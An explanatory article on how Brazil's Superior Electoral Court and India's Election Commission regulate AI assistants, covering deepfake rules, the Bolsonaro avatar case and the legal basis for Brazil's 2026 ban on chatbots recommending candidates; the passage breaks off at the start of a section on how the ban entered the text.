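# Election Authorities as Regulators of AI Assistants

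## What election authorities do and why AI assistants concern them

An election authority is a public body that runs elections, judges disputes about them, or does both. It ordinarily handles voter rolls, ballots, campaign spending and political advertising. In the past few years, several election authorities have also written rules for artificial intelligence, mostly about the fake videos and recordings that campaigns publish. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE) went further in 2026 by making rules for AI assistants. These are general-purpose conversational products, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI, that use a large language model to answer questions on any subject. The court forbade these assistants to recommend a candidate, even to a user who asks.

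Election authorities have reason to care what chatbots tell people, because many people use them and because they may be persuasive. In *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election*, Michelotti and Dourado (2026) report that by July 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and handled 18 billion messages a week. Brazil was among its top three countries, with around 140 million messages a day. These figures cover messages on all topics, not just politics. Michelotti and Dourado also point to research suggesting that conversations with chatbots can shift people's attitudes, though they acknowledge that some observers think the alarm about generative AI and elections is overblown.

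### Commissions, ministries and courts

The technical literature calls an election authority an "electoral management body" and classifies them by their independence from the government of the day. The Election Commission of India (ECI) is an independent commission. The constitution puts it in charge of national and state elections, and ministers do not direct it. In Denmark and Singapore, a government department organises the vote. Spain has a mixed model, in which the Interior Ministry handles the logistics and a Central Electoral Board of judges and law professors supervises.

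Countries differ in who decides electoral disputes. In India, a losing candidate who wants to overturn a result goes to an ordinary High Court. Mexico has a specialised electoral court, separate from the institute that runs its elections. In Brazil, which has no electoral commission, a branch of the judiciary called the Electoral Justice both runs elections and rules on disputes. Its highest court, the TSE, writes the regulations for each election, runs the electronic voting system, registers presidential candidates and gives the final ruling in most electoral disputes.

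In Brazil, the seven justices who adopt a rule about AI later decide what it means and who has broken it. A commission like India's can issue an instruction, but if a company resists, a separate court decides the dispute. The Brazilian arrangement is fast, but it also concentrates a lot of power. Michelotti and Dourado object that a small group of judges with limited technical expertise decides the final text of the AI rules, and that some of these judges also sit on the Supreme Federal Court (three of the seven seats belong to that court).

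Twenty-seven regional electoral courts sit below the TSE, one for each state and one for the Federal District. They organise elections in their territory and hear appeals from local electoral judges. In a general election, complaints about candidates for governor or Congress start with them, while complaints about presidential candidates go straight to the TSE. Much of their AI work involves small, local cases. In *Recurso Eleitoral (11548)*, for example, the regional court for the state of Paraíba (TRE-PB) upheld a fine on a candidate in the town of Pocinhos who had posted an AI-manipulated video on social media without labelling it.

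Electoral prosecutors, who are members of the public prosecution service on electoral duty, work alongside these courts. They can investigate, file complaints and give opinions in cases that others bring. Parties, coalitions and candidates can also file complaints, and they have a strong incentive to watch each other's advertising. The system relies heavily on that incentive, which becomes a problem when what needs watching is a private conversation with an AI assistant.

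### How an assistant answers "who should I vote for?"

Suppose a voter in Recife types that question into an assistant. Before the question reaches the language model, the provider (the company that offers the assistant to the public) uses software to place it inside a longer text. This text usually opens with system instructions, which are standing directions that the user does not see. They can cover the date, the user's country, the tone to take and how to handle politics. The text also includes earlier turns of the conversation and sometimes stored notes about the user.

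The model then uses all this text to compute a probability for every possible next word fragment. The software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training. The provider first trains the model on an enormous body of writing, which gives it most of its facts and any slant in that writing. The provider then trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Habits such as politely declining to name a candidate usually come from this later stage.

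A model's training ends at some date, often before the parties have chosen their candidates, so many assistants run a web search when asked about a current race. The model writes a search query, and the software fetches some pages and adds their text to the question and the instructions. The answer then depends heavily on which pages the search returned. An answer based on a newspaper's comparison of the candidates will differ from one based on a party's own site.

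Finally, some providers use a second, smaller model as a filter. It checks the question before the assistant answers, or the answer before the user sees it, and can send a stock reply linking to the electoral court instead.

A provider can intervene at each of these points. Retraining is slow and tends to change the product everywhere, which is a large change to make for one country's election. New system instructions can take effect within hours and only for Brazilian users, but models do not always follow them, especially in long conversations. Search settings can favour official sources or exclude partisan ones. Filters handle direct questions about voting well. They do worse with questions like "I care about crime and low taxes, who fits?", where the user never mentions voting and a fair summary of the programmes may still amount to a recommendation.

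Because the software picks each fragment with some randomness, two voters who type identical words can get different answers. A provider can make some answers much more likely than others, but it cannot know in advance which one its assistant will give the voter in Recife.

It can also be unclear who "the provider" is. A small company can rent a large developer's model and write its own system instructions, or it can download a model with public weights and run it on its own machines, where the developer has no control over it. Michelotti and Dourado worry about what Brazilians call "mini-techs", small firms that offer AI services without any local representation. These firms are harder for a court to find and contact than a company like Google.

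### What the 2024 rules covered

The TSE's first AI rules, which were unrelated to this machinery, amended its standing regulation on campaign advertising. The TSE (2024) published them in Resolution 23.732 on 4 March 2024, ahead of that year's municipal elections.

Article 9-B requires whoever is responsible for a piece of electoral propaganda to state prominently that AI made or altered its images or sound, and to name the technology. An audio clip needs the notice at the start, a still image needs a watermark, and a printed leaflet needs the notice on every page with AI-made or AI-altered material. The article exempts logos, touch-ups to picture quality, and the common montage in which a candidate and an ally appear to have posed together.

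Under the same article, a campaign may use a chatbot or avatar to talk to voters if it discloses this, but the bot may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. If it does, the provider must take the service offline, on its own initiative or on a judge's order.

Article 9-C bans deepfakes, meaning synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a person, living, dead or fictional, to help or harm a candidacy. The ban applies even with the person's permission. As a penalty, the candidate can lose their registration or, after the election, their office.

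Article 9-D requires companies whose services carry political content to act against the spread of blatantly false claims that could damage the electoral process, and to assess their services' impact on that process in election years. Article 9-E makes these companies jointly liable if they do not immediately take down certain kinds of material, including AI content without the proper label.

Critics found the package inadequate even within its intended scope. Michelotti and Dourado call the measures insufficient and describe the 2024 campaign as full of AI-made misinformation and deepfakes. In *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, the electoral-law specialists Coura, de Liz and Gomes argued that the rules treated similar things differently by letting campaigns publish labelled synthetic media but banning deepfakes. They argued that this distinction no longer made sense because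 making a deepfake used to require altering a real video, whereas generative AI can now make the same product from nothing.

The gap was wider for assistants. All four articles cover material that somebody publishes, carries or circulates. The closest they come to an assistant is the campaign bot, whose messages are the campaign's own speech. A lawyer could perhaps read article 9-E broadly enough to cover an assistant that gives a false voting date. But the remedy in that article is to make content or an account unavailable, and it is unclear what content that would be when the user has already read the answer.

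### The Bolsonaro avatar

The best-known test of the deepfake ban shows how much evidence an election authority has when the material is public. On 25 July 2026 the Liberal Party (PL) held its national convention in São Paulo and launched Senator Flávio Bolsonaro's run for president. His father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, could not attend because he was under house arrest, serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt. According to Stan (2026), in *Brazil banned Bolsonaro from speaking. His AI avatar spoke anyway*, the authorities had also ordered him to stay silent. The party instead showed a video avatar of him with a synthesised voice. *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (TVT News, 2026) reports that the simulated ex-president described himself as jailed and silenced by an arbitrary decision, and asked supporters to welcome his son with open arms.

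A federation of left-wing parties led by the Workers' Party (PT) filed a complaint asking the court to have the video taken down. It argued that the video was an unlawful use of AI and amounted to campaigning before the legal start date. Flávio Bolsonaro's lawyers answered that a party convention is not electoral propaganda. They also stressed that the delegates had been warned that the video was AI-generated (Grecchi, 2026, *Eleições 2026*).

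The dispute ran through August. The justices met on the 13th to seek a common approach but did not quite agree on one. On 1 September the TSE voted 4–3 against any punishment. The court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, wrote the leading opinion. He reasoned that the message addressed party members at a closed event and contained no explicit request for votes. *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro* (Abrão, 2026) reports that he held this view even though the party had streamed the convention on YouTube. The dissenters thought the AI manipulation should count whether or not anybody asked for a vote.

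The dissenters had a point, because Article 3-C of the 2024 rules had extended the labelling duty and the deepfake ban, where applicable, to political content outside the official campaign period. The event was also hard to describe as "closed", since anyone in Brazil could watch it on a phone.

In a separate 5–2 vote, the court defined deepfakes. The Associated Press, in *Electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026), quotes the core of the definition as "synthetic content produced or manipulated via artificial intelligence or equivalent technology", realistic enough to create, reproduce or alter the image, voice or speech of a living, dead or fictional person. The ban applies only when such content is used as electoral propaganda.

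The realism requirement looks like a retreat from an earlier decision that called the ban "objective", meaning that nobody had to prove the video could mislead a voter. That decision, included in Election Judgments, a collection of electoral rulings in English, cited a case in which Justice André Mendonça upheld a fine over an AI video of Donald Trump endorsing a local candidate. Mendonça voted with the majority on the avatar. The new definition could also affect cases beyond the Bolsonaros. On the day of the judgment, Jornal de Brasília reported in *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) that the outcome of more than 50 election cases could depend on it.

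### A published video and a private answer

Nobody in the avatar case disputed that the PL had shown the video, and the justices could watch it and argue about it. Now suppose the assistant told the voter in Recife that Flávio Bolsonaro was the best choice, or the worst.

A party chose the avatar's words, but it is unclear who is speaking when an assistant answers a question. No campaign commissioned the answer, no employee of the provider wrote it or read it before it went out, and the user only asked the question.

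Nobody else saw it, either. Published material leaves a trail that a complainant can take to court. In another case before the TSE, the complaint over an AI video listed 30,600 views, 2,487 likes, 283 shares and 448 comments, on a profile with about 727,000 followers. An assistant's answer has an audience of one. If the assistant favours one candidate in a million conversations, the rival campaigns, who do most of the policing in Brazilian elections, may never find out. The provider's logs could show it, but those are private conversations and the provider holds them. (A user can post a screenshot, of course. Then the answer is public, though a single screenshot is poor evidence of what the assistant tells everyone else.)

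Deleting a deepfake from a platform stops people from seeing it there, but deleting the Recife conversation would leave the assistant just as likely to give the next voter the same answer. To change the answer, a court has to get the provider to change the product, through its training, instructions, search settings or filters.

That also limits whom the law can address. For a deepfake, the court can pursue the candidate, the party, the person who posted it and the platform that hosted it. For the assistant's answer, it can realistically pursue only the provider, possibly a foreign company with no office in Brazil. A legal rule about what an assistant may say in its answers, as distinct from a rule about what people publish, is an output rule. In practice, it regulates how a company builds and runs a general-purpose product. The questions that decided the avatar case, whether the event was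 closed and whether the speaker asked for votes, hardly apply to a private answer given to one voter at that voter's request.

### When an election court becomes a regulator

Michelotti and Dourado call the TSE the "de facto regulator" of AI in Brazil. A de facto regulator sets and enforces duties for a technology although no law names it as the regulator. When they wrote in March 2026, Brazil's general AI bill was stuck in the lower house of Congress with no date for a vote, and the court was acting in its place. They did not mean the term as praise, since they consider the court overburdened and its powers cover only elections.

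It is easy to call an election authority a regulator of AI assistants, so three tests are useful. The first is whether it sets binding rules for the companies that provide the technology, rather than only giving advice. The second is whether it checks compliance and has some way to find out what a product does other than waiting for a complaint. The third is whether it punishes breaches with orders or fines that a large company would notice.

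In 2024 the TSE met these tests only in part, and only for published content. It had set duties for platforms, but checking was limited because article 9-D required companies to assess their impact on the election without requiring them to file the assessment with the court. Platforms could be held liable under the rules, but in a case like the one in Pocinhos the candidate was penalized. Until the 2026 rules, no duty applied to AI assistants' answers, so the TSE had nothing to check or punish. India's ECI has issued advisories on labelling AI content, but they address parties and candidates, who do not write an assistant's answers.

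## The legal basis for authority over AI answers

Brazil's Elections Law does not mention AI assistants. The TSE regulates their answers under general powers that Congress gave it between 1965 and 2017, before the public had used any such product. India's Election Commission relies mainly on one clause of a constitution that took full effect in 1950. In both countries, it is debatable whether powers meant for ballots, posters and broadcasts extend to private answers from AI assistants.

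### From the Electoral Code to the 2026 resolution

In Brazil, the legal authority starts with the Electoral Code of 1965. The code's opening article, as published on the presidency's legislation site (Planalto, *L4737*, 2025), gives the TSE the power to issue instructions for the code's faithful execution. Article 23, item IX, repeats this power in its list of the court's functions. The instructions are general rules, which the TSE publishes as numbered resolutions.

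The Elections Law of 1997 (Law 9.504) adds two grants of authority that are more specific. Article 105 lets the TSE issue the instructions needed to carry out the law, within limits. Article 57-J, which Congress added in 2017, requires the TSE to regulate the law's articles on online campaigning (57-A to 57-I) in line with the technology that exists at each election, and to promote good-practice rules for online campaigns. The regional electoral court of Ceará (TRE-CE) publishes an annotated copy of the law, *Lei n.º 9.504/1997 (Lei das Eleições)* (1997).

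Pontalti, Lisboa and colleagues (2026), in *Integridade da informação nas eleições e plataformas digitais*, read article 57-J as a deliberate choice by Congress to set the main rules itself and have the TSE keep them current, because no statute could keep up with the technology. They point out that Congress has not changed the structure of the online articles since 2017, while the court has rewritten its own rules before nearly every election.

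Those rules are in Resolution 23.610, the TSE's standing regulation on campaign advertising. The preamble of TSE's *Resolução nº 23.610* (2019) cites article 23 of the code and articles 57-J and 105 of the law. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024), which brought in the first AI rules, and TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which contains the ban on recommending candidates, cite the same three provisions. The subject matter, however, has grown. In 2019 the online chapter dealt with where campaigns could advertise, paid boosting of posts, and campaign messages. A 2021 amendment defined mass messaging. In 2024 the TSE retitled the chapter to cover "political-electoral content" as well as propaganda, although the articles it was regulating are about propaganda.

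The TSE treated AI assistants' answers as campaign advertising by putting the recommendation ban in article 28 of the resolution. That article implements article 57-B of the law, which lists the forms that online electoral propaganda may take: candidates' and parties' own sites, messages to addresses they have collected, and social networks or similar applications. Content on those networks must come from candidates, parties, or private individuals who do not pay to boost it.

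The TSE gave little explanation for regulating an assistant's answers under articles on propaganda. The rapporteur, Kassio Nunes Marques, wrote in his vote that the ban was meant to prevent algorithmic interference in how people decide their vote. That purpose is reasonable, but it does not explain why those articles cover an assistant's answers. The TSE approved the whole resolution unanimously on 2 March 2026.

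### What article 105 allows

Article 105 gives the TSE until 5 March of the election year to issue its instructions, after a public hearing with the parties' representatives. The instructions must have a "regulatory character" and may not restrict rights or establish sanctions different from those in the Elections Law. Resolutions published after 5 March do not apply to that year's election.

The TSE followed the procedure in 2026, holding its hearing on 4 February. It counted 326 contributions on the propaganda rules, some from the hearing and some submitted online. TSE's *Contribuições SRE*, a 232-page table, sets out the online submissions and the court's answers. Article 105 guarantees a hearing only to political parties, so it gave the providers of AI assistants no right to speak before the court regulated their products. The consultation was nevertheless open to others, and several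 civil-society groups used it to ask for rules on AI providers.

The substantive limits are harder to satisfy. In his vote, Nunes Marques declares the resolution strictly compliant with article 105, but when he quotes the article he replaces its words about rights and sanctions with an ellipsis. He also describes issuing instructions as the court's duty, whereas under the article the court "may" issue them. Judges often shorten quotations, and the ban could still be lawful, but he never explains how a rule against answering a voter's question avoids restricting anybody's rights.

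The recommendation ban plausibly affects the rights of the provider, which has an interest in running its product as it likes, and of the user, who has an interest in asking for an opinion and getting one. Brazil's constitution says that nobody has to do or refrain from doing anything except by virtue of law. *Poder regulamentar no sistema jurídico brasileiro*, an article on the regulatory power of the executive branch, states the usual doctrine that the holder of such power may issue general rules but may not create new law. Article 105 is a serious problem for the ban if it creates new law, but much less of one if the ban only spells out something that the Elections Law already prohibits.

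The TSE has been more careful about sanctions. The paragraph containing the ban sets no penalty, so any punishment has to come from other provisions. According to TRE-CE, article 57-C of the law already sets a fine of R$5,000 to R$30,000 for anyone responsible for spreading unlawful online propaganda. Article 57-I lets a court suspend access to unlawful content for up to 24 hours, and the period doubles with each repetition. For a company the size of Google or OpenAI, the fine is trivial and the suspension is the more serious penalty, but the wording of article 57-I fits a web page better than a conversation.

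Brazil's Civil Procedure Code, the general law on court procedure, also lets a judge impose a daily fine on a company that ignores an order. Because lawyers treat this fine as a way to make the company obey, not as punishment for the original breach, it can be large without conflicting with article 105.

The TSE also relies on existing penalties against candidates. Its resolution on electoral offences, TSE (2026), classes the unlawful use of synthetic content as misuse of the media and, depending on the circumstances, as abuse of political and economic power. Both were already offences. The court has decided what counts as committing them but has not changed the penalties set by Congress.

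The drawback of this arrangement is that the TSE can create new duties for providers much more easily than it can create matching penalties. Ferreira, a retired prosecutor who also worked on the study by Pontalti and colleagues, sees strong signs that the electoral courts still lack sanctions and procedures robust enough to make platforms comply. Her article concerns the 2024 duties on disinformation, but the same problem affects the 2026 ban.

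### The 2022 disinformation ruling

The Supreme Federal Court has already examined how far the TSE's rule-making can go. On 20 October 2022, ten days before the presidential run-off between Lula and Jair Bolsonaro, the TSE issued Resolution 23.714. It banned spreading claims that were knowingly false or gravely out of context and that damaged the integrity of the election, including voting and counting. According to Pontalti and colleagues, the TSE could order a platform to remove a specific web address and fine it R$100,000 to R$150,000 for each hour of delay, starting two hours after it received notice. The TSE's president could then extend a decision to identical posts elsewhere without a new judgment for each copy.

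The prosecutor-general, Augusto Aras, challenged the resolution in ADI 7261, a direct action of unconstitutionality, which contests a rule in the abstract rather than its application in a particular case. Aras argued that the TSE had taken over Congress's job of making electoral law and had opened the way to censorship. Justice Edson Fachin, who had been president of the TSE until that August, refused to suspend the resolution, and the full court backed him. According to Pontalti and colleagues, the court found that the resolution stayed within the TSE's rule-making power and was not general prior censorship, because it served to protect the electoral process and built on the electoral courts' earlier rules and precedents.

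The TSE's best precedent is the court's decision to let its 2022 resolution stand, even though the resolution came out more than seven months after the 5 March deadline and carried hourly fines far above any in the online-propaganda articles. The court might therefore not be very strict about a ban that the TSE adopted on time and without a new penalty.

There are two reasons for caution. The Supreme Federal Court shares three justices with the TSE, so it is not an entirely separate reviewer. More importantly, the 2022 resolution targeted falsehoods about the election itself. An assistant that tells a user "on what you've told me, candidate X fits you best" has not lied or cast doubt on the voting machines. ADI 7261 therefore gives weaker support to a rule against opinions than to one that protects the electoral process from lies.

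### What the 2025 platform ruling left to electoral law

In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Federal Court changed the general law on platform liability by holding article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, the country's 2014 internet law, partly unconstitutional. Article 19 had made a platform liable for a user's post only if the platform disobeyed a court order to remove it. The justices held that this gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. The case is known as Tema 987, after its number on the court's list of questions whose answers bind lower courts.

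*Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026) describes what replaced the old court-order rule. A platform is now generally liable if it fails to act after someone notifies it of unlawful content. The court-order rule still applies to defamation and similar offences, and to neutral services that do not interfere with content. For paid and boosted content, the court presumes that the platform knew. For a list of very serious crimes, the platform must work to prevent the content from circulating at all, and is liable for systemic failures.

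Under the ruling's second thesis, the new regime does not displace the specific provisions of electoral legislation or the TSE's own normative acts ("os atos normativos expedidos pelo TSE"). Pontalti and colleagues conclude that electoral law remains a separate system alongside the general one, with its own principles and tools. Ferreira also reads the ruling as not applying directly to elections.

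The country's highest court mentioned the TSE's normative acts alongside legislation, which helps the TSE. But the exception leaves those acts in place without establishing that each of them complies with article 105, so a resolution that exceeded the TSE's powers before June 2025 would still exceed them.

The exception also preserved a conflict between the Elections Law and the TSE's rules. Article 57-B of the law still says that a provider is liable for boosted content only if it disobeys a specific court order. Since March 2026, the TSE's resolution has dropped that condition for four kinds of boosted content, including false claims about the voting system and political violence against women, so on its face a regulation has overridden a statute. Boselli and colleagues argue that article 57-B has the same constitutional defect as article 19 of the Marco Civil, so the Supreme Federal Court's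 reasoning should count against it too. They may well be right, but the Court did not decide that point, and they themselves ask the TSE to say clearly which of its overlapping rules prevails.

All of this concerns material that users post. An assistant's answer comes from the provider's own system, so neither the old article 19 nor its replacement fits it well. A provider would struggle to argue in its defense that the words were a third party's. Tema 987 also gives the TSE little help in establishing its authority over such answers.

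### India: a power in the constitution

The Indian Commission gets its authority from the constitution, so it does not need a statute. Article 324 gives it "superintendence, direction and control" of the electoral rolls and of the conduct of national and state elections. Parliament may also legislate on elections and has done so, mainly in the Representation of the People Acts of 1950 and 1951.

The Supreme Court of India explained how article 324 relates to legislation in *Mohinder Singh Gill v. Chief Election Commissioner* (1978). At the 1977 general election, a mob disrupted the count in the Punjab constituency of Firozpur and destroyed ballot papers. The Commission cancelled the poll and ordered a new one across the whole constituency. Gill, who said he had been about to win, objected that the 1951 Act provided for new polls only at the polling stations affected. The court held that article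 324 could support the wider order. The Commission must follow any valid law Parliament has made, but where no law covers the situation, article 324 is a "reservoir of power" that it can use to secure a free and fair election, provided that it acts fairly and in good faith.

Six years later, in *A. C. Jose v. Sivan Pillai* (1984), the court held that the Commission could not use its reservoir of power to override the Act or its rules. The Commission had used electronic voting machines at 50 polling stations in Parur, Kerala, when the Act and its rules provided for ballot papers. The court ordered a new poll at those stations.

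If the statute does not deal with a subject, Brazil's TSE may have no basis for issuing instructions on it, because its instructions carry out a law. In India, by contrast, the Commission can use its own power on subjects the statute does not cover.

The Commission's best-known instrument is the Model Code of Conduct, a set of rules for parties, candidates and governments that applies from the announcement of an election until it ends. It began in Kerala in 1960 as an agreement among parties, and Parliament has never enacted it. A breach is not in itself an offence, although some of the conduct it prohibits, such as bribing voters, is a crime under statute.

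The Commission can still enforce the Code to some extent. It can reprimand a politician in public, and in April 2019 it barred Yogi Adityanath, the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, from campaigning for 72 hours. It can also suspend or withdraw a party's official recognition under its order on party symbols. In 2013 a parliamentary committee recommended giving the Code statutory force. The Commission has resisted this, arguing that court proceedings would outlast the election.

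These sanctions work on people who want something from the Commission, such as a party symbol or permission to keep campaigning. A company that offers an AI assistant wants neither, and it never agreed to the Code.

### The argument for reaching AI answers

Neither authority has published a full argument from its general powers to the answers of an AI assistant. The best case for one has four premises:

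1. An election authority may act to protect fair elections.
2. Electoral law reaches private companies as well as parties and candidates.
3. An assistant's answer about a candidate is relevantly like campaign propaganda.
4. A regulation is enough, without a new statute.

If all four hold, the authority may regulate what assistants tell voters about candidates. They are not equally secure.

### Protecting fair elections

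Few dispute that election authorities exist to protect fair elections, but that aim has no obvious limit. Newspapers, priests, employers and relatives all influence votes, so a body that could regulate anything that affects an election could regulate most of public life. On a narrow reading of their powers, the TSE can carry out particular laws and the Indian Commission can conduct polls, but neither has a general power to protect voters from influence.

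Both supreme courts have taken a broader view. In *Gill*, the Indian court treated the conduct of elections as including whatever a fair result requires, at least where Parliament has not legislated. In ADI 7261, the Brazilian court let the TSE act against disinformation that was not propaganda in the traditional sense. The lack of a boundary is little reason to reject this premise, but it is a reason to examine the other premises closely, since they have to supply one.

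### Reaching private companies

Brazilian electoral law already regulates companies in some detail. TRE-CE's text of the Elections Law bars electoral propaganda on any company's website, even if it is unpaid. It requires campaigns to buy boosting directly from a provider with a legal presence in Brazil, and it forbids broadcasters from giving a candidate privileged treatment. India's 1951 Act restricts the publication of exit polls and requires printers to put their names on election leaflets.

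A provider's lawyer could respond that most of these rules treat the company as a carrier of other people's speech and limit its liability for that reason. Under article 57-F of the Brazilian law, a company that hosts unlawful propaganda is responsible only if it demonstrably knew about the material beforehand. A rule on AI outputs, by contrast, makes a provider responsible for text that no one at the company has read.

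That argument works for hosts but less well for the others on the list. The rule on broadcasters covers their own programming, and the ban on propaganda on company websites applies regardless of who wrote it. An AI provider also chose to build its system and can adjust the system's instructions and filters, whereas a host cannot adjust its users' opinions. Electoral law applies to companies in both countries, but in India it has done so mainly where Parliament has explicitly provided for it, as in the rules on printers and exit polls. Whether an authority can make a foreign company comply is a separate question.

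### Whether an answer is like propaganda

In Brazil, the legal basis for the 2026 ban depends largely on whether an assistant's recommendation counts as electoral propaganda. If it does, article 57-C of the Elections Law arguably forbids the recommendation already, because it appears on a company's site. The ban would then only apply an existing prohibition to a new technology, as article 57-J directs the TSE to do. If it doesn't, the ban is a new restriction that Congress never enacted.

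AI answers resemble propaganda most clearly in their effect. An assistant's recommendation can win a candidate votes, as an advertisement can, and one system can make it to a very large number of voters. Boselli and colleagues, whose organisations had asked for a rule on AI providers, cite a 2025 survey by the research group Aláfia Lab which found that 9.7% of Brazilians, and 13.3% of those aged 25 to 34, used AI chatbots as a source of information. They worry about invented facts and unequal treatment that no one else can see. These are good reasons to want a rule, but they do not show that the answers are propaganda, because they would apply equally to an assistant's answers about vaccines or pensions.

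An AI assistant's answer differs considerably from campaign advertising, because no campaign ordered it and the voter asked for it in private. The TSE's resolution exempts private messages from the propaganda rules when an individual sends them to people who have agreed to receive them. The exemption does not cover companies, so the provider cannot rely on it. But it shows that the TSE regards private political conversation, at least between people, as different from advertising.

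The Supreme Federal Court has also protected what looks like a similar form of speech. The Elections Law once prohibited radio and television stations from spreading opinions for or against a candidate during the campaign. The court unanimously struck down that prohibition in ADI 4451, decided in June 2018, as TRE-CE records in its notes. The 2026 ban forbids AI systems to give opinions ("emitir opiniões") in an electoral context. Broadcasters use public frequencies, which normally justifies regulating them more than other companies. Since they may nonetheless tell the whole country what they think of a candidate, it is not obvious why a software company's AI system may not give its opinion to one person who asks.

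The TSE can reasonably reply that ADI 4451 protected journalists and comedians, who have opinions and a constitutional freedom to express them, whereas an assistant is a product whose provider will usually deny that its answers represent the company's view. The ruling also left in place the rule against giving a candidate privileged treatment, and an assistant that systematically favours one candidate is more like a breach of that rule than an editorial. The TSE's ban covers both hidden, consistent slants and one-off answers that compare the candidates with what the voter says they want, but this reply is weaker for the one-off answers.

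Indian law makes the comparison even harder. The 1951 Act prohibits displaying "election matter" to the public by television or similar apparatus in the last 48 hours before a poll, and defines the term as matter intended or calculated to influence the result. A private answer is hardly a display to the public, and it is difficult to say who intended it to influence the result.

### Regulating without a new statute

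Timing gives the TSE a practical reason to act by regulation. Under Article 16 of Brazil's constitution, a law changing the electoral process does not apply to an election held within a year of the law taking effect. For such a law to bind assistants in the election of 4 October 2026, Congress would have needed to pass it by early October 2025, while the TSE had until 5 March 2026 to issue regulations.

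But this can be used against the court. The one-year rule stops politicians from changing the rules when they can already see who would benefit. If the TSE may introduce a substantial new prohibition seven months before a vote, an unelected body can do what the constitution denies to Congress. The defence has to be that a proper instruction only carries out existing law and does not change it. That is true of the recommendation ban only if a recommendation already counted as propaganda, so this defence also depends on the comparison with propaganda.

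The Indian Commission would face a different difficulty, because article 19 of India's constitution allows restrictions on free speech only by law and only on listed grounds, which include public order and defamation but not fair elections. In *Bijoe Emmanuel v. State of Kerala* (1986) the Supreme Court held that a government department's instructions, with no statute behind them, could not restrict this freedom. A Commission order on what providers' assistants may say about candidates would invite the same challenge. Providers could also argue that there is no gap in the law for article 324 to fill, because India's Information Technology Act already regulates online intermediaries and gives the powers under it to the government.

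The Commission could make two arguments for regulating assistants, but both are weak. The first is that in *Union of India v. Association for Democratic Reforms* (2002), the Supreme Court relied on article 324 to have the Commission require candidates to disclose their criminal records, assets and education, although no statute then did so. But that case gave voters more information by putting duties on people who had chosen to run, while a rule for assistants would restrict what voters can learn by putting duties on outsiders. The second is that article 19 protects citizens and a foreign company is not one, but the voters who use the assistants are citizens.

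India's Election Commission would probably need an Act of Parliament to control what AI assistants say. Its constitutional power is broad, but no one has shown that it supports speech rules for companies, and the Commission's Model Code does not bind them. Without such an Act, the Commission would have to keep using the removal powers that other laws provide for posts.

In Brazil, the weakest premise is that an assistant's answer is like propaganda. The TSE has express authority to update the rules on online campaigning, and ADI 7261 suggests that the Supreme Federal Court will read that authority broadly. But the TSE lacks a reasoned account of why those rules should cover a private answer that a voter requested and no campaign paid for. A provider contesting the ban would do best to challenge that premise first, citing ADI 4451.

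## The ban on recommending candidates

The recommendation ban is in § 1º-C of article 28 of the TSE's standing regulation on campaign advertising (Resolution 23.610/2019). The paragraph has an opening clause and four items. Items I and II cover what AI assistants tell voters about candidates and parties, and items III and IV cover sexual images of candidates and advertising that attacks women in politics.

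### The wording

The table splits the TSE's text into short pieces and translates each one.

| Part | Portuguese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "É vedado aos provedores de aplicação que ofertem sistemas de inteligência artificial" | Application providers that offer artificial intelligence systems may not |
| Opening, continued | "ou por tecnologia equivalente, ainda que solicitado pela(o) usuária(o)" | (or by equivalent technology), even if the user requests it: |
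| I | "ranquear, recomendar, sugerir ou priorizar candidatas(os), campanhas, partidos políticos, federações ou coligações" | rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, political parties, federations or coalitions |
| II | "emitir opiniões, indicar preferência eleitoral, recomendar voto" | give opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote |
| II, continued | "ou realizar qualquer forma de favorecimento ou desfavorecimento político-eleitoral" | or engage in any form of political-electoral favouring or disfavouring |
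| II, end | "de maneira direta ou indireta, inclusive por meio de respostas automatizadas" | directly or indirectly, including through automated answers |
| III | "criar ou promover alterações em fotografia, vídeo ou outro registro audiovisual" | create or make alterations to a photograph, video or other audiovisual record |
| III, continued | "que contenha cena de sexo, nudez ou pornografia envolvendo candidata ou candidato" | containing a scene of sex, nudity or pornography involving a candidate |
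| IV | "formular publicidade eleitoral que represente ato de violência política contra a mulher" | devise electoral advertising that amounts to political violence against women |

"Application provider" is a term from Brazil's 2014 internet law for anyone who offers a service over the internet. The ban has no size threshold, so it binds both OpenAI and a start-up that rents a model and adds a chat window. It also binds a newspaper that puts an AI chatbot on its site. A developer that only publishes a model's weights probably falls outside the ban, because it offers no service to the public. TSE's *Portaria nº 463 de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026), which sets out who must file a compliance plan, includes providers whose users can generate synthetic content with generative AI.

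Voters are free to ask an assistant to recommend a candidate. Barreiros Neto's *Propaganda Política*, a booklet on the website of the Bahia electoral court's training school, has a separate entry on this question, and § 1º-C imposes no duty on users. But the provision's opening clause removes the provider's most obvious defence, that the assistant only did what the user wanted.

Item II is the hardest to interpret because it starts with three specific acts and ends with a very general one. Boselli and colleagues treat the general clause as the actual prohibition and the specific acts as examples of it. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026), a study of how assistants answer voting questions, describes the rule more broadly, as forbidding tools to influence the voter's choice, directly or indirectly, although the word "influence" does not appear in the text. If a voter asks whether a candidate has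 a corruption conviction, a true answer may change that person's vote. The answer would breach the rule as ITS Rio describes it, but if "disfavouring" means treating one candidate worse than the others, it would be lawful as long as the assistant answers the same question about everyone. The second reading is better, since almost any useful political fact can influence somebody.

§ 1º-C also gives no dates for the ban. The resolution took effect when the TSE published it on 4 March. Another of its rules prohibits publishing new AI-made content that shows a candidate, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. Because § 1º-C sets no such period, its ban seems to apply all the time. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) treated it that way in April, when it reported that chatbots were still naming their preferred candidates.

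In April, the ban covered recommendations of political parties, which exist all year. A provider could reasonably argue that it did not yet cover candidates, because Brazilian parties choose them at conventions in July and August. The ban is part of a standing regulation, so it will also apply to the 2028 municipal elections unless the court changes it.

### How the ban entered the text

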